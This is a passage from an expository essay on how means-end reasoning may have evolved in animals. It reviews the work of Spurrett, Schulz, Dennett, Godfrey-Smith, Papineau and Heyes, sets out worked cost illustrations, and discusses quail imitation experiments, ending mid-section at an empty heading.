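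So a common scale doesn't require explicit goals, and it may have arisen long before them. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, supports this with model-free reinforcement learning, a family of computer methods that choose by stored values of past actions. Such a program can begin by acting at random, then adjust its choices using the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it expected. In some problems it comes close to the best possible policy, although it has no record of which situation follows which action. Some neurons in the midbrain seem to signal a similar difference. Schultz, Dayan and Montague found that these neurons didn't change their activity when an expected reward arrived, but responded to an unexpected sign of a later one.

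Spurrett calls this a kind of existence proof but treats it cautiously, because programmers often give such a program a ready-made description of its situation. A chess program doesn't have to tell bishops from pawns by sight, so "model-free" can understate how much information it has been given. He therefore adds an argument from anatomy. Animals use the same limbs for many purposes, and a dog can't walk and scratch itself at the same time. The nervous system has to settle such conflicts before signals reach the muscles, and values can influence behaviour at that point even in an animal with no model of the world. Platt and Glimcher recorded from brain circuits that control eye movements in monkeys. Before a monkey moved its eyes, the activity for each target varied with how much juice the monkey could expect for looking there.

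It is harder to establish how widespread such scales are. Spurrett treats learning from reward as a sign that an animal has values of this kind, and researchers have found such learning in insects, crustaceans and cephalopods as well as in vertebrates. But a bee that learns which flowers hold the most nectar may still have no way of weighing nectar against danger. Evidence for comparison across different kinds of reward comes from fewer species. Shizgal and Conover's rats traded off sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain, and Klein, Deaner and Platt found neurons in monkeys that reflected the value of both social rewards and drinks. Spurrett expects most animals to have a patchwork of partial comparisons, with some urgent behaviour bypassing them.

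If Spurrett is right about the order of events, means-end reasoning would have evolved more easily. An animal that foresees the results of its actions gains nothing unless it can also evaluate them. He suggests that it would do this with the same sensitivity to reward that already guided its ordinary behaviour. The common scale would then have been useful before planning evolved, and planning could have used it later. On his account, animals could rank their options without explicit goals, so the benefits of ranking can't by themselves explain why explicit goals evolved.

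### Schulz: computing a response instead of storing it

Armin Schulz argues that desires can make an animal's cognition more efficient by sparing it from storing a long list of connections between situations and actions. By a desire he means an explicit representation of what to do, which the animal consults when choosing. He develops this argument in *Efficient Cognition* (2018). Earlier, in *The benefits of rule following* (2013), he had complained that Sterelny does not make clear what an animal gains or loses by having desires instead of drives.

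In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz distinguishes this saving from the one that belief-like states provide. An animal might take cover whether it sees, hears or smells a predator. If it first forms a single representation that a predator is near, it needs only one connection to taking cover. Belief-like states therefore shorten the list by grouping perceptions, while explicit motivation lets the animal compute its response without a list. The chapter *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making* attributes this second saving to patterns in how an organism responds, not to patterns in the states of the world.

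His example is an ape choosing which coalition to join. Even if the scene is complicated, the right choice may depend on little more than the coalition's size and the ape's place in the hierarchy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there are ten possible coalition sizes and ten possible ranks. A table of responses would have 100 entries. The rule "join if the coalition has more members than there are apes ranked above you" gives all 100 answers. If changes in the group make larger coalitions necessary, an ape with the rule can revise it once, while an ape with the table would have to revise many entries. A short rule could not replace the table, however, if the right answers followed no pattern.

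Computing a response takes more time and attention than producing a stored one. Schulz therefore expects explicit motivation to be useful where the right response depends on many perceptual details, where the animal can compute it fairly easily and where the environment changes often. He claims only that explicit motivation lets an animal do the same things more efficiently, whereas Papineau looked for an action that simpler creatures could not produce at all.

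The philosopher Shannon Spaulding pressed Schulz on this in an online exchange, and he conceded that some decisions are hard to make by reflex. An animal that represents A as the cause of both B and C can act on A immediately when it wants B. Schulz thinks a simpler animal could mimic this if it learned quickly enough which action worked. But the simpler animal would still have to learn by trying, and a first mistake can be harmful.

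A more basic difficulty is that nobody has measured the saving. The review of *Efficient Cognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses Schulz's example of an organism that uses representations to replace 16 behavioural dispositions with eight. A reflexive organism's dispositions are only connections in its nervous system, not a list it consults. It is therefore unclear how to compare the resources needed to maintain eight more of them with those needed to form and manipulate representations, or why changing the dispositions should take any attention. Schulz also argues that the animal could put the energy it saves on neural tissue into a larger body. According to the review, this helps only where there is enough food to fuel that body.

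Schulz's explicit rules also differ from explicit goals. The ape's rule specifies an action. It would specify a goal only if it were something like "have strong allies", and the ape would then need general information about which actions bring that about. Schulz's argument shows how a compact rule can replace a table when responses follow a pattern, but it doesn't establish whether a set of goals together with a model of what actions do is also more compact than a set of habits.

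### An illustrative storage count

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than any real brain. Suppose an animal meets S situations, can perform A actions and has G goals. With separate habits, it stores what to do in each situation for each goal, which takes G × S entries. With a shared model, it stores what follows each action in each situation, plus one entry for each goal, which takes S × A + G entries. With 100 situations and four actions, the totals are as follows.

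| Goals | Entries for separate habits | Entries for a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 401 |
| 4 | 400 | 404 |
| 5 | 500 | 405 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 420 |

The shared model is smaller from the fifth goal on. Each further goal adds 100 entries to the habits but only one to the model, because every goal draws on the same information about what actions do. In general, the model is smaller when G is greater than S × A / (S − 1), which is only slightly more than A if there are many situations. An animal with 50 possible actions would need 51 goals before the model was smaller than the habits. This supports Sterelny's suggestion that preferences are useful when there are many things worth wanting, but not his suggestion that they are useful when there are many possible actions. By this count, each new action enlarges the model and leaves the number of habits unchanged.

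A shared model can also be easier to adjust. If a fallen tree blocks a path, the animal changes one entry in the model. With separate habits, it may have to change its response for every goal it used to reach by that path, and in every situation along the way.

The count treats all entries as the same size, which favours the model. A habit specifies one of four actions, which takes 2 bits, but an entry in the model specifies one of 100 situations, which takes about 6.6. Measured in bits, the model is smaller than the habits only when there are at least fourteen goals.

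Habits can also share structure. A single rule to flee from hawks could replace 100 entries, and hunger and thirst could share a route to a pond that offers both food and water. Grouping situations would also shrink the model, but often by less, because the model must distinguish situations that call for the same response but lead to different results.

A wrong habit spoils the animal's response to one situation for one goal, while a wrong entry in its model can cause mistakes in pursuit of any goal. Errors also accumulate over a chain of predictions. If each step has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, there is only about a 77 per cent chance that all the steps in a five-step chain are right.

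Using a model also takes more computing time, because the animal has to work out where its actions lead, whereas a habit supplies an action immediately. With four actions available at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of five actions. A good search method would not need to examine them all, but it would still take longer than using a habit. The animal could save time by storing the answers it works out, but it would then be building up the table of habits that the model was meant to replace.

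## The rehearsal view: reasoning spares an animal costly mistakes

Learning habits can be dangerous, a drawback that counting stored entries leaves out. An animal learns habits by trying things, and while some failed tries waste only a minute, others injure the animal. On the rehearsal view, means-end reasoning evolved because it lets an animal predict what an action would lead to and reject a bad one without trying it. The idea goes back at least to the 1940s, and its best-known supporters differ on how much the animal must be able to do.

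### Models, theories and filters

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that thought predicts events by imitating them. A thinker translates an external process into symbols, derives further symbols from these, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation. The symbols may be words or numbers, but Craik supposed that patterns of nerve activity could also serve as symbols. An engineer can thus find out whether a bridge would bear a train without building bridges and sending trains over them. The model has to work like the real thing in the relevant respects, but it doesn't have to look like the real thing. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was an arrangement of pulleys on levers, yet it combined oscillations so that their sum followed the height of the tide.

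Craik thought models were useful because they are cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the original. A model ship in a tank, for example, is cheaper than an ocean liner. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose. Craik thought that animals do this in a more limited way when they represent danger before it comes and so avoid "repeated bitter experience". He offered this as a hypothesis and admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty.

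Craik's animal example is weaker than his bridge example. To avoid a danger signaled by a smell, an animal only needs to associate the two, which it can learn through classical conditioning. It doesn't have to compare the results of fleeing and staying. Craik's small-scale model amounts to means-end reasoning only because it includes the organism's own possible actions.

The slogan that our hypotheses can die in our stead comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, traces it to a lecture Popper gave in Cambridge in 1977. Popper (1968) had earlier described a "third world" of objective contents of thought, which includes scientific theories. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books connected the two ideas. An animal may die when its expectations turn out to be wrong, but people need not, because their theories belong to the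 third world and not to their bodies or genes. Criticism can therefore destroy a theory without harming anyone. On this reading, the slogan describes an advantage that people have over animals and explains little about how an animal might come to share it.

Daniel Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), extended the slogan to animals. He imagines a tower of creatures that all improve by generating candidates and testing them. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs. Their genes vary blindly, and the organisms with bad designs die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring a reward. Dennett notes that this works well as long as no early error kills the animal. Popperian creatures screen their possible actions beforehand and never perform the really stupid ones. The higher kinds keep the methods of the lower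 ones, and people are creatures of all these kinds.

Dennett argues that this sorting needs a filter, and that the filter must contain information about the world, or it would do no better than tossing a coin. The information need not form a replica of the world. A flight simulator lets pilots make otherwise fatal errors safely, but pilots who had only read a book about every emergency would still do far better than pilots who learned by trial and error in the air. The information must be able to influence the choice before the animal acts. Dennett thinks this often happens through bodily reactions, as the thought of a dangerous act can bring on nausea, giddiness or fear, which makes the animal hold back.

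### When a cue is worth using

Inner trial is an elaborate way of making behaviour depend on information, and even the simplest way doesn't always benefit the animal. Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Adaptive plasticity* (1996), from his book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, concerns the choice between adjusting behaviour to what the animal perceives and always doing the same thing. Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, quotes Godfrey-Smith's two requirements for cognition to be useful. Conditions that affect the animal's well-being must vary, and they must have a stable relation to something the animal can observe. For example, an animal couldn't usefully adjust its behaviour to the presence of predators if they were always near, or if nothing it could perceive went with their presence.

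Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), put a condition of this kind into symbols. Their example is a jellyfish that can either swim away from a possible predator or stay where it is. They assume that if it had to do the same thing all the time, constant swimming would be the better policy. In a slightly simpler notation than theirs, the symbols are:

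- *p*, the probability that a predator is near;
- *L*, the loss from staying instead of fleeing when a predator is near;
- *W*, the waste from fleeing instead of staying when no predator is near;
- *m*, the probability of missing a predator that is near;
- *f*, the probability of a false alarm when no predator is near;
- *c*, the cost of growing and running the sense organ and its nerves.

Responding to the cue beats constant swimming if

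(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *W* > *p* × *m* × *L* + *c*

The left side is what the jellyfish saves by resting when it is safe and it correctly detects no threat. The right side is what it loses when it rests near a predator it has missed, plus the cost of the equipment. Godfrey-Smith's chapter takes the cue as given and counts only the costs of wrong decisions, assumptions he drops in the next chapter, *The signal detection model*. With *c* at zero, the condition becomes

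(1 − *f*) / *m* > (*p* × *L*) / ((1 − *p*) × *W*)

The left side is now the ratio of how often the animal rests when it is safe to how often it rests when it is in danger, which is 1 for a useless cue. The right side measures how much more missed predators matter than needless flight, and it is above 1 whenever constant swimming is the better fixed policy. So a useless cue never helps, and the more missed predators matter relative to needless flight, the more reliable a cue must be to help.

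Suppose a predator is nearby a tenth of the time, resting near one means a loss of 50, and fleeing for nothing means a loss of 2. The right side is then 5 divided by 1.8, or about 2.8. A jellyfish that misses 10 per cent of predators and gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time scores 8 on the left and should use the cue. If it misses 30 per cent, it scores about 2.7 and would do better to keep swimming. It could still make this sensor useful by fleeing at fainter touches. If that reduced its misses to 15 per cent and raised its false alarms to 40 per cent, it would score 4. Turner and colleagues conclude that the first, unreliable senses could benefit animals only if they accepted more of one kind of error to reduce the other.

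### What planning needs besides

The jellyfish meets this condition without any information about what swimming does for it, because selection has paired the touch with the response. Learning can likewise pair a cue with a response in a rat, so the condition explains why animals respond to cues but not why any of them plan.

Planning can help only in situations that neither selection nor learning has covered. Even then, wrong tries must be harmful, the animal must have time to think, and what it already knows about its actions must still hold. Godfrey-Smith's mixture of variability and stability therefore applies at another level, since particular actions must keep their usual effects in a situation that is new as a whole. Papineau's primate, for example, has never faced a predator with no apples to hand, but shaking the tree still brings down apples.

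The ability must also repay what it costs to maintain. If *N* is the number of new situations in a life, *E* the number of errors that planning saves in each, *h* the harm an error does, *t* the cost of the time spent thinking and *U* the lifetime cost of upkeep, then planning pays if

*N* × (*E* × *h* − *t*) > *U*

### An illustration with five untried actions

In a hypothetical case, an animal in a new situation has five actions it has never tried there, and only one of them works. If it tries them blindly and never repeats a failure, the right one is equally likely to come in any of the five positions. The animal therefore makes between 0 and 4 wrong tries, or 2 on average.

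A planner picks the right action at once 70 per cent of the time. In the other 30 per cent, it makes one error and then tries the remaining four actions blindly, which adds 1.5 errors on average. It therefore averages 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75, errors per new situation, which is 1.25 fewer than without planning. Suppose upkeep is a burden of 100 units over a lifetime and thinking takes no time. Planning then makes up for its upkeep after 80 new situations if each error does 1 unit of harm, and after only 4 if each error does 20.

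These figures depend heavily on the planner's accuracy. A planner that picks correctly with probability *q* saves 2.5*q* − 0.5 errors. At 30 per cent accuracy it saves a quarter of an error and needs 400 new situations to offset its upkeep at the lower figure. At 20 per cent it saves nothing, because a blind first pick succeeds just as often. A planner with a misleading model would do worse than chance.

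Popper's slogan fits cases where errors are fatal. An animal that picks blindly has a 20 per cent chance of surviving one such situation and a 0.8 per cent chance of surviving three. The planner has about a 34 per cent chance of surviving three. That would be a huge advantage, although an animal that could walk away would do better than either.

Once the blind learner has found the action that works, it can use that action whenever the situation returns, so from then on the planner makes no fewer mistakes there than the learner does. Suppose both animals face 800 situations in a lifetime and the learner needs only one success to learn what works.

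| Different situations | Encounters with each | Errors saved by planning | Net gain if an error costs 1 | Net gain if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 19,900 |
| 80 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| 8 | 100 | 10 | −90 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.5 | −97.5 | −50 |

All four lives contain the same number of decisions, so a busy or complicated life doesn't in itself favour planning. Repetition over generations can make a response innate, which also reduces the benefit of planning. But learning often takes more than one success, so planning would prevent more mistakes than the calculation suggests. The calculation also treats every new situation as equally hard, so it can't replace simulations of animals that have to navigate.

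### Cheaper ways to avoid the same mistakes

The comparison so far has overstated the advantage of planning, because few animals try things blindly. Dennett's own examples show how much harm an animal can avoid without comparing possible actions. Infants who have just learned to crawl are reluctant to move onto a sheet of glass over a drop, even if they have never fallen. A rat that has eaten a new food and then vomited will avoid food that looks or smells like it. Both are sometimes too cautious, since the glass is safe and, in the experiment, a drug had caused the vomiting.

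Suppose that inherited fears and learned aversions let an animal without a model pick the right action on its first try half the time in the five-action case. It then makes 1.25 wrong tries on average. The planner now saves only half an error per new situation, because the fears and aversions, which need less upkeep, already prevent most of the errors that planning would. To make up for its upkeep, the planner needs 200 new situations if each error does 1 unit of harm, and 10 if each does 20.

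Dennett counts such filters as Popperian. He credits mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates with using general information to sort their options before acting. Godfrey-Smith objects that this sets the bar too low. If any use of experience to narrow down behaviour is enough, then so is classical conditioning. That standard would include the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, though few people would say it tests hypotheses. The worm has 302 neurons and can be classically conditioned, and researchers have reported that it avoids food that has made it sick.

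Godfrey-Smith reserves the term "Popperian" for animals with an inner test that works out what would happen if they performed an action. Suppose an animal sees the wind move a branch and fruit fall. It can learn by association to expect fruit when the wind blows. It can also learn to shake branches by trial and error, but only if it happens to shake one first. To shake the branch because of what it saw, it has to grasp that its own push would have the same effect as the wind. Godfrey-Smith suspects that a real inner test may depend on causal reasoning of this kind. He is confident that people have such a test and thinks some mammals and birds might.

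Selection favours anything that prevents harmful mistakes, whether or not it involves reasoning, so the rehearsal view needs to explain why reasoning in particular evolved. Seth similarly objects to inferring complex mechanisms from complex behaviour. He uses Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach, whose path looks intricate because the sand is uneven, although the ant only follows a rule for turning away from obstacles. The rehearsal view can explain means-end reasoning only if animals faced dangers too varied for inherited fears and too new for learned aversions. It works best for an animal that often faces unfamiliar combinations of familiar things.

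### The model must itself be learned

An animal has to learn most of its model of what its actions do, because it isn't born knowing their effects in every place it might live. If it learns by trying things out, it seems to suffer from the same mistakes that reasoning is supposed to spare it, only earlier.

One reply is that the animal can learn when mistakes do little harm. Dennett describes experiments from the 1930s and 1940s in which rats explored a maze that contained no food or other reward. When the experimenters later put something valuable in the maze, these rats found it much more easily than rats that had never been there. They had learned the layout when a wrong turn had almost no consequences. Behaviourists tried to save the idea that all learning needs a reward by proposing that exploration satisfied a curiosity drive. Dennett thinks this made their theory vacuous, because any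 place with something to learn would then count as rewarding. But he agrees that a powerful learning system must have some such appetite for information.

The five-action case shows how much the timing of errors matters. Suppose that building the model takes 50 extra errors, made in play at a loss of 1 each, which raises the total loss from planning from 100 to 150. If later errors also carry a loss of 1, the animal now needs 120 new situations to make up the total. If they carry a loss of 20, it needs only 6. Early exploration is therefore a good strategy for an animal with a safe youth and a dangerous adulthood, but a poor one for an animal whose mistakes are about equally harmful throughout life. The animal can also use the same facts for several goals, which spreads the loss further.

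A harder version of the objection is that a model is most accurate about the places and actions the animal knows well, where it also has good habits. In a wholly strange place its habits fail, but its model is likely to fail too. Craik had noticed that any model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. Assuming 70 per cent accuracy in new situations overlooks this problem. The animal could achieve that accuracy only if the new situation consisted largely of parts it had met elsewhere, and if it stored what it knew about those parts in a form it could recombine. It would therefore need the explicit general information that Papineau requires. Selection can favour such information because it helps the animal avoid errors, but this doesn't explain how an animal came to store it.

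### Papineau's objection from imagination

Papineau raises a different difficulty in *Human Minds*. He thinks the ability to find new means can't have begun with imagining an action and picturing what follows, though he doesn't deny that people discover new means this way.

Papineau thinks that imagining a scene activates some of the same parts of the sensory cortex as seeing it, so that imagination is a fainter kind of perception. The monkeys in his coconut story seemed unable to learn from watching that they could put coconuts in the fire themselves. If an animal that learns only by conditioning isn't moved to act by seeing an action succeed, he argues, it is even less likely to be moved by a fainter version of that sight. Imagination could guide such an animal only after it had become able to learn from watching others. He speculates that this ability arose when a tendency to copy movements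 combined with a vicarious pleasure in another's success. The pleasure would reinforce the tendency to copy, and an imagined success could then do the same.

The argument works well against the idea that imagination alone could prompt an animal to do something it had no inclination to do. But rehearsal can still be useful for stopping actions. In the five-action case, the animal is already going to try something, and it benefits if the thought of a bad action stops it. Papineau's own premise supports this. The sight of a drop makes a crawling infant hang back, so a faint copy of that sight might make it hang back a little too, without any capacity for imitation. Such a filter could reject actions the animal was about to perform, but it would never give a monkey the idea of putting a coconut in the fire.

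The comparison between imagining and watching is also open to question. On Papineau's account, the monkeys had performed no action for the reward to strengthen. But if an animal's imagining its own movement partly activates the system that produces it, as imagining a red square partly activates the visual system, then an imagined reward would have something to strengthen. Papineau's argument doesn't exclude this, because he describes only the sensory side of imagination and has the animal picture somebody else. The suggestion would need evidence that animals can rehearse movements in this way. It is most plausible for movements they have often made, such as a primate shaking a tree, and least plausible for actions they have never performed.

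The objection also does not apply to every animal. Japanese quail, the counterexample to Papineau's last proposal, are moved to act by seeing a means succeed. If they could also imagine a successful action, by Papineau's reasoning the image should move them to act too.

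## The late-origin view: imitation, language and culture

Papineau's objection to the rehearsal view implies that an animal can learn a new means by imagining it only after it can learn by watching others. If so, means-end reasoning has a social origin, and perhaps a recent one. On the late-origin view, the full ability depends on something that few or no other animals share with people. Supporters disagree about whether this is imitation, language or a culture that passes on ways of thinking, and about how much natural selection had to add.

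### What animals pick up from each other

Animals acquire plenty of behaviour from each other without learning what it leads to. The habit of pecking open milk bottles to get at the cream spread rapidly among British blue tits in the 1940s, and that of washing potatoes in the sea has spread among macaques in Japan. Papineau points out that such habits can spread just because animals follow each other around. A young tit that follows an experienced one to a milk bottle can then learn to open the bottle by trial and error.

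Papineau, in *The Cultural Origins of Cognitive Adaptations*, separates four kinds of social learning.

| Kind | What the learner gets from the other animal | What it must still find for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus enhancement | An introduction to the right place or object | The behaviour |
| Goal emulation | The information that something is there, such as grubs under a log | A way of getting it |
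| Blind mimicry | The movements | What the movements are good for |
| Learning about means to ends | The movements and the result they bring | Nothing further, if it wants the result |

He expects to find the first two in a wide range of species and blind mimicry in fewer. He knows of little evidence for the last outside our own species.

The last kind is difficult because conditioning gives an animal no way to learn an action it has only watched, as Papineau's third-hand story about the coconuts illustrated. A quail that sees another quail peck a lever and receive food may come to link the two sights, but this won't make it peck. Papineau and Heyes allow that such a bird has, in a sense, the information that pecking brings food. But this information lies in a link between two perceptions, so it can't combine with hunger to make the bird peck. The same is true of anything an animal merely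 watches, including events in which no animal takes part.

Copying also raises the correspondence problem, which is how an observer matches a movement it sees to one of its own. When a quail pecks a lever, it sees the lever come towards it, which looks nothing like another quail pecking. Some psychologists think solving this problem requires sophisticated abilities, such as adopting another's perspective. Heyes has proposed a solution based on associative learning, and researchers who study birds often just assume an innate tendency to mimic.

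### Mimicry plus a vicarious reward

Papineau suggests that animals could have overcome the limits of conditioning by combining blind mimicry with vicarious pleasure in another's success. A hungry observer sees another animal perform an action and then eat. Mimicry inclines the observer to perform the action too, and the vicarious pleasure rewards this inclination. Ordinary instrumental conditioning then disposes the observer to perform the action when hungry.

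The proposal is attractive because it requires only a new source of reward, not a new form of learning. But it works only if a reward can strengthen an inclination the animal has not acted on, whereas instrumental conditioning normally strengthens actions the animal has performed. Papineau also does not explain why selection would have favoured pleasure at another animal's meal before that pleasure helped any animal learn.

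Papineau acknowledges that the mechanism produces only another disposition, which is a more serious limitation for an account of means-end reasoning. A primate that learned to shake apple trees by watching a hungry companion would be no better able to use the fact that shaking brings down apples against a predator than one that had learned by shaking trees itself. It would need some further change to store the information explicitly. The mechanism also requires somebody to copy, so it doesn't explain how a person can learn from seeing a coconut fall into a fire by chance. Papineau counts learning from inanimate nature as a separate part of advanced human reasoning.

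### The quail experiments

The best evidence that another species learns the means to an end by watching comes from Japanese quail. Akins and Zentall (1998) let untrained quail watch a trained bird press a lever with either its beak or its feet. Half of the observers saw the trained bird get food, and the other half saw it press repeatedly without getting food. When the observers then had access to the lever, those that had seen the bird get food tended to use the same part of the body it had used. For the others, the method they had watched did not affect the proportions of pecking and stepping.

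This is a good comparison because both actions operate the same lever. If the observers had learned only that the lever was worth approaching, they would have had no reason to prefer the method they had watched. Blind mimicry can't explain the result either, because the other half would then have copied too.

Dorrance and Zentall (2001) found that the observers also had to be hungry while they watched. Birds that were hungry only later, when they could use the lever, did not copy. This is odd if a watching quail stores the fact that pecking yields food, because it should be able to use that fact whenever it becomes hungry. Papineau notes that his own mechanism predicts the result, since a bird that isn't hungry would get no vicarious satisfaction from watching another bird eat.

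Papineau mentions two other explanations. A well-fed quail may simply pay no attention to food. Or the sight of another quail eating may be a secondary reinforcer, an idea he credits to Heyes. Quail feed in company, so each bird has often seen others eat while satisfying its own hunger, and the sight could have become rewarding in itself. Papineau leaves it to his readers to design experiments that would decide between the three explanations. One possibility is to rear quail that always feed alone. If they still copied only successful birds, that would count against the secondary reinforcement account. To test the attention account, experimenters could check whether well-fed observers remember other details of the demonstration, such as where the trained bird stood.

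Papineau and Heyes use the first experiment to examine the usual choice between rational and associative explanations. In the rational explanation, the bird infers that its own pecking will produce food because the other quail's did, and it decides to peck because it wants food. Secondary reinforcement combined with mimicry provides an associative explanation, so the rational one is not the only option, even though standard conditioning seems unable to explain the result.

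In 2006, Papineau and Heyes proposed a test based on outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make a reward unattractive after training to see whether the animal immediately stops working for it. The observers would see pecking produce one food and stepping produce another that looks different but is just as palatable. They would then eat their fill of one of the foods before their turn at the lever. If watching had only given them an urge to peck or step at the sight of the lever, the meal should not affect which action they performed. If they had learned which action produces which food, they should perform the action for the devalued food less often. Nobody had run the experiment at the time.

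They argue that even the second result would not establish that quail are rational. The birds might have associated each action with its food, and being full of one food might then inhibit the action linked to it. Each time an experiment rules out one associative explanation, a richer one can replace it. But calling the bird rational may mean only that there are no limits on what it can infer from its information, which is untrue of any real animal and doesn't explain what this one did. They want researchers to specify the mechanism instead.

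They object to the labels, but the devaluation test would still be informative. If the birds passed, they would have learned, by watching, which outcome follows which action, and not just acquired an urge to peck. The test would not show whether they could use this information in other ways, such as to avoid pecking when the food it released would attract a rival.

### Which ability came first

If quail can learn new means to an end by watching others, at least this ingredient of human reasoning can arise without language. The rest of the ability might still be a by-product of language, or of the capacity to understand other minds. Tomasello, a psychologist who has compared apes with children, has argued that true imitation depends on understanding what the other animal intends. Papineau thinks the obstacle for most animals is more basic, because conditioning gives them no way to learn from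 what they merely observe.

Papineau also argues that understanding of mind could not have produced means-end reasoning, because understanding other minds already requires such reasoning. On one standard theory, people understand each other by applying general knowledge about minds, which requires that they can already reason from general facts. On the other, they simulate another person's decisions with their own decision-making system, which must then already exist. He complains that most work on the subject assumes means-end reasoning without saying so. His argument is strongest against a fully developed understanding of mind. A simple sensitivity to where others are looking requires neither reasoning from general facts nor simulating decisions, and it might have helped animals learn from one another.

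Papineau is less sure about language. If language evolved to give people more information, and much of this information was general, it would have been useless to creatures that couldn't reason with it. But the first speakers might have exchanged only particular facts, such as that a tiger was coming or that a certain tree had fruit. A creature run by dispositions can act on facts like these. Language might later have come to express general claims, while a change in the brain let conclusions from those claims set new dispositions. Papineau has no definite objection to this sequence, but he finds it equally plausible that some means-end reasoning came before language. He thinks the gap between a creature with no means-end reasoning and one that can discuss general facts is so large that he expects there was an intermediate stage.

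Carruthers, in *Thinking in language?*, gives language a larger role. He suggests that the mind's partly separate systems could exchange information through sentences of natural language, in both conscious and non-conscious thought. This would solve Papineau's opening problem, since a sentence could combine facts about a talkative barber with facts about the route to Camden. It would also suggest that animals without language can combine much less information. But combining facts isn't enough to select an action. The listener or thinker still has to turn a sentence about what leads to what into a movement, and Papineau's argument that selection must have supplied this link applies here too.

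*The cognitive niche* treats intelligence as an adaptation to a life that depends on knowledge and on other people. People used reasoning to overcome the fixed defences that plants and animals had evolved. They made weapons and traps, drove game together and removed the poison from plants. Planning is worthwhile in such a life because a hunter who designs a new trap benefits before his prey can evolve a defence. Cooperation and language would also let others use the design. This explains why selection favoured better reasoning in people who could already reason a little, as Papineau also expects. He supposes that once means-end reasoning, language and understanding of mind all existed, each made improvements in the others more useful.

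### How genes can take over what animals learn

A late origin leaves little time for selection to assemble a complex ability. It also makes the "hammer and nail" difficulty more serious, because parts that are useless alone would have had to appear together. Papineau proposes that learning can solve this second problem. If animals already learn the whole ability, a gene that supplies any one part is immediately useful, because it leaves less to learn.

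His example is the woodpecker finch of the Galapagos Islands, which uses twigs and cactus spines to probe branches for grubs. The finch has to find a tool, sometimes shape it, hold it in its beak and poke it into the right places. A gene for picking up twigs wouldn't help a finch that never probed with them. But in a population of finches that learned to probe, a bird with the gene would master the skill sooner and more reliably, so the gene would spread. Genes for the other parts of the skill could then spread one at a time.

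The idea comes from a computer simulation by Hinton and Nowlan (1987). They bred a population of simple neural networks, each with 20 connections, and a network gained an advantage only if all 20 had the right setting. With two possible settings for each connection, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Networks that got all their settings from their genes almost never had the right combination, so there were almost no differences in fitness for selection to act on. When networks could also change their settings during their lives, genes for correct settings spread.

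A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a network inherits ten correct settings and has 1,000 attempts to guess the other ten at random. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the network has about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. One more correct gene halves the number of combinations left to guess and raises that chance to about 86 per cent. Each correct gene therefore improves the network's chance of success, even though no single setting is useful by itself.

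Papineau thinks social learning matters because learning a complex skill alone may be almost as unlikely as inheriting it. If each animal has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the skill, the chance that at least one in a group of 20 will discover it is 88 per cent, and the others can then learn it from that animal.

Genes can take over a skill only if it also stays useful for many generations, since an animal can't easily change a technique it inherits. Papineau therefore doubts that genes took over particular ways of hunting as humans moved between environments, but language and an understanding of causes or of other people are useful everywhere. People also copy habits that harm them, such as smoking. Habits that pass from parents to children avoid this problem, because a habit that leaves people with fewer children also leaves fewer people to pass it on. Even when genes do take over,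 they need not replace learning altogether. Young woodpecker finches don't need to see an adult use a tool, but they still take a month or two of practice to become good at it.

The same process could affect what people want. Selection favours reproduction, yet it has given people desires for food, warmth and sex instead of a single desire to reproduce. Papineau argues that our ancestors could not have worked out whether a present choice would eventually lead to more offspring, so they did better with more immediate goals. True beliefs are another such goal. Somebody may have realised that true beliefs help people get what they want, and others may have copied the practice of seeking them. Genes that made children quicker to pick up this desire for truth from the people around them would then have had an advantage.

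But this may be circular as an account of how means-end reasoning began. Papineau thinks genes are most likely to take over complex skills in animals that can learn about means by watching, because these animals can copy the whole skill and will copy only what works. That ability is part of what needs explaining. He allows that cruder social learning might sometimes be enough, for instance if animals mimic blindly but keep doing only what turns out to be rewarding. Unless the process began that way, genetic takeover can explain only how selection improved reasoning that already existed.

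### Heyes: mechanisms of thought as cultural inheritance

Heyes has since argued that culture can produce new mental mechanisms as well as new beliefs and techniques. She includes causal reasoning among these mechanisms, along with language, understanding of other minds and imitation itself. In her view, people acquire these mechanisms through social interaction, and selection acts on the different versions that groups pass on.

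Selection of this kind doesn't require genes. Papineau retells a fable by the philosopher Matteo Mameli about butterflies that lay their eggs on the kind of plant they hatched on. A storm makes one butterfly lay hers on a more nutritious kind. Her descendants keep to that kind and multiply until they make up the whole population. The butterflies have evolved a new preference by natural selection, although no gene has changed. A way of reasoning that parents taught their children could spread by the same process.

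If Heyes is right about causal reasoning, the ability could be very recent, and there would be no need to find a separate genetic change for each part of it. Papineau would point out that children easily acquire language and an understanding of other minds from limited evidence, which he takes to show that selection has favoured genes that help. He also argues that culture alone could not have given thought control over behaviour. A supporter of Heyes could reply that ordinary conditioning might have done so. Children are rewarded for following spoken instructions, and a child who has learned to follow other people's instructions may come to follow her own. If deliberate thought controls behaviour in this way, each child could learn the link that Papineau attributes to genes. This reply still relies on inherited abilities to learn and to understand speech, but it doesn't require selection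 for means-end reasoning itself.

### Relations between relations

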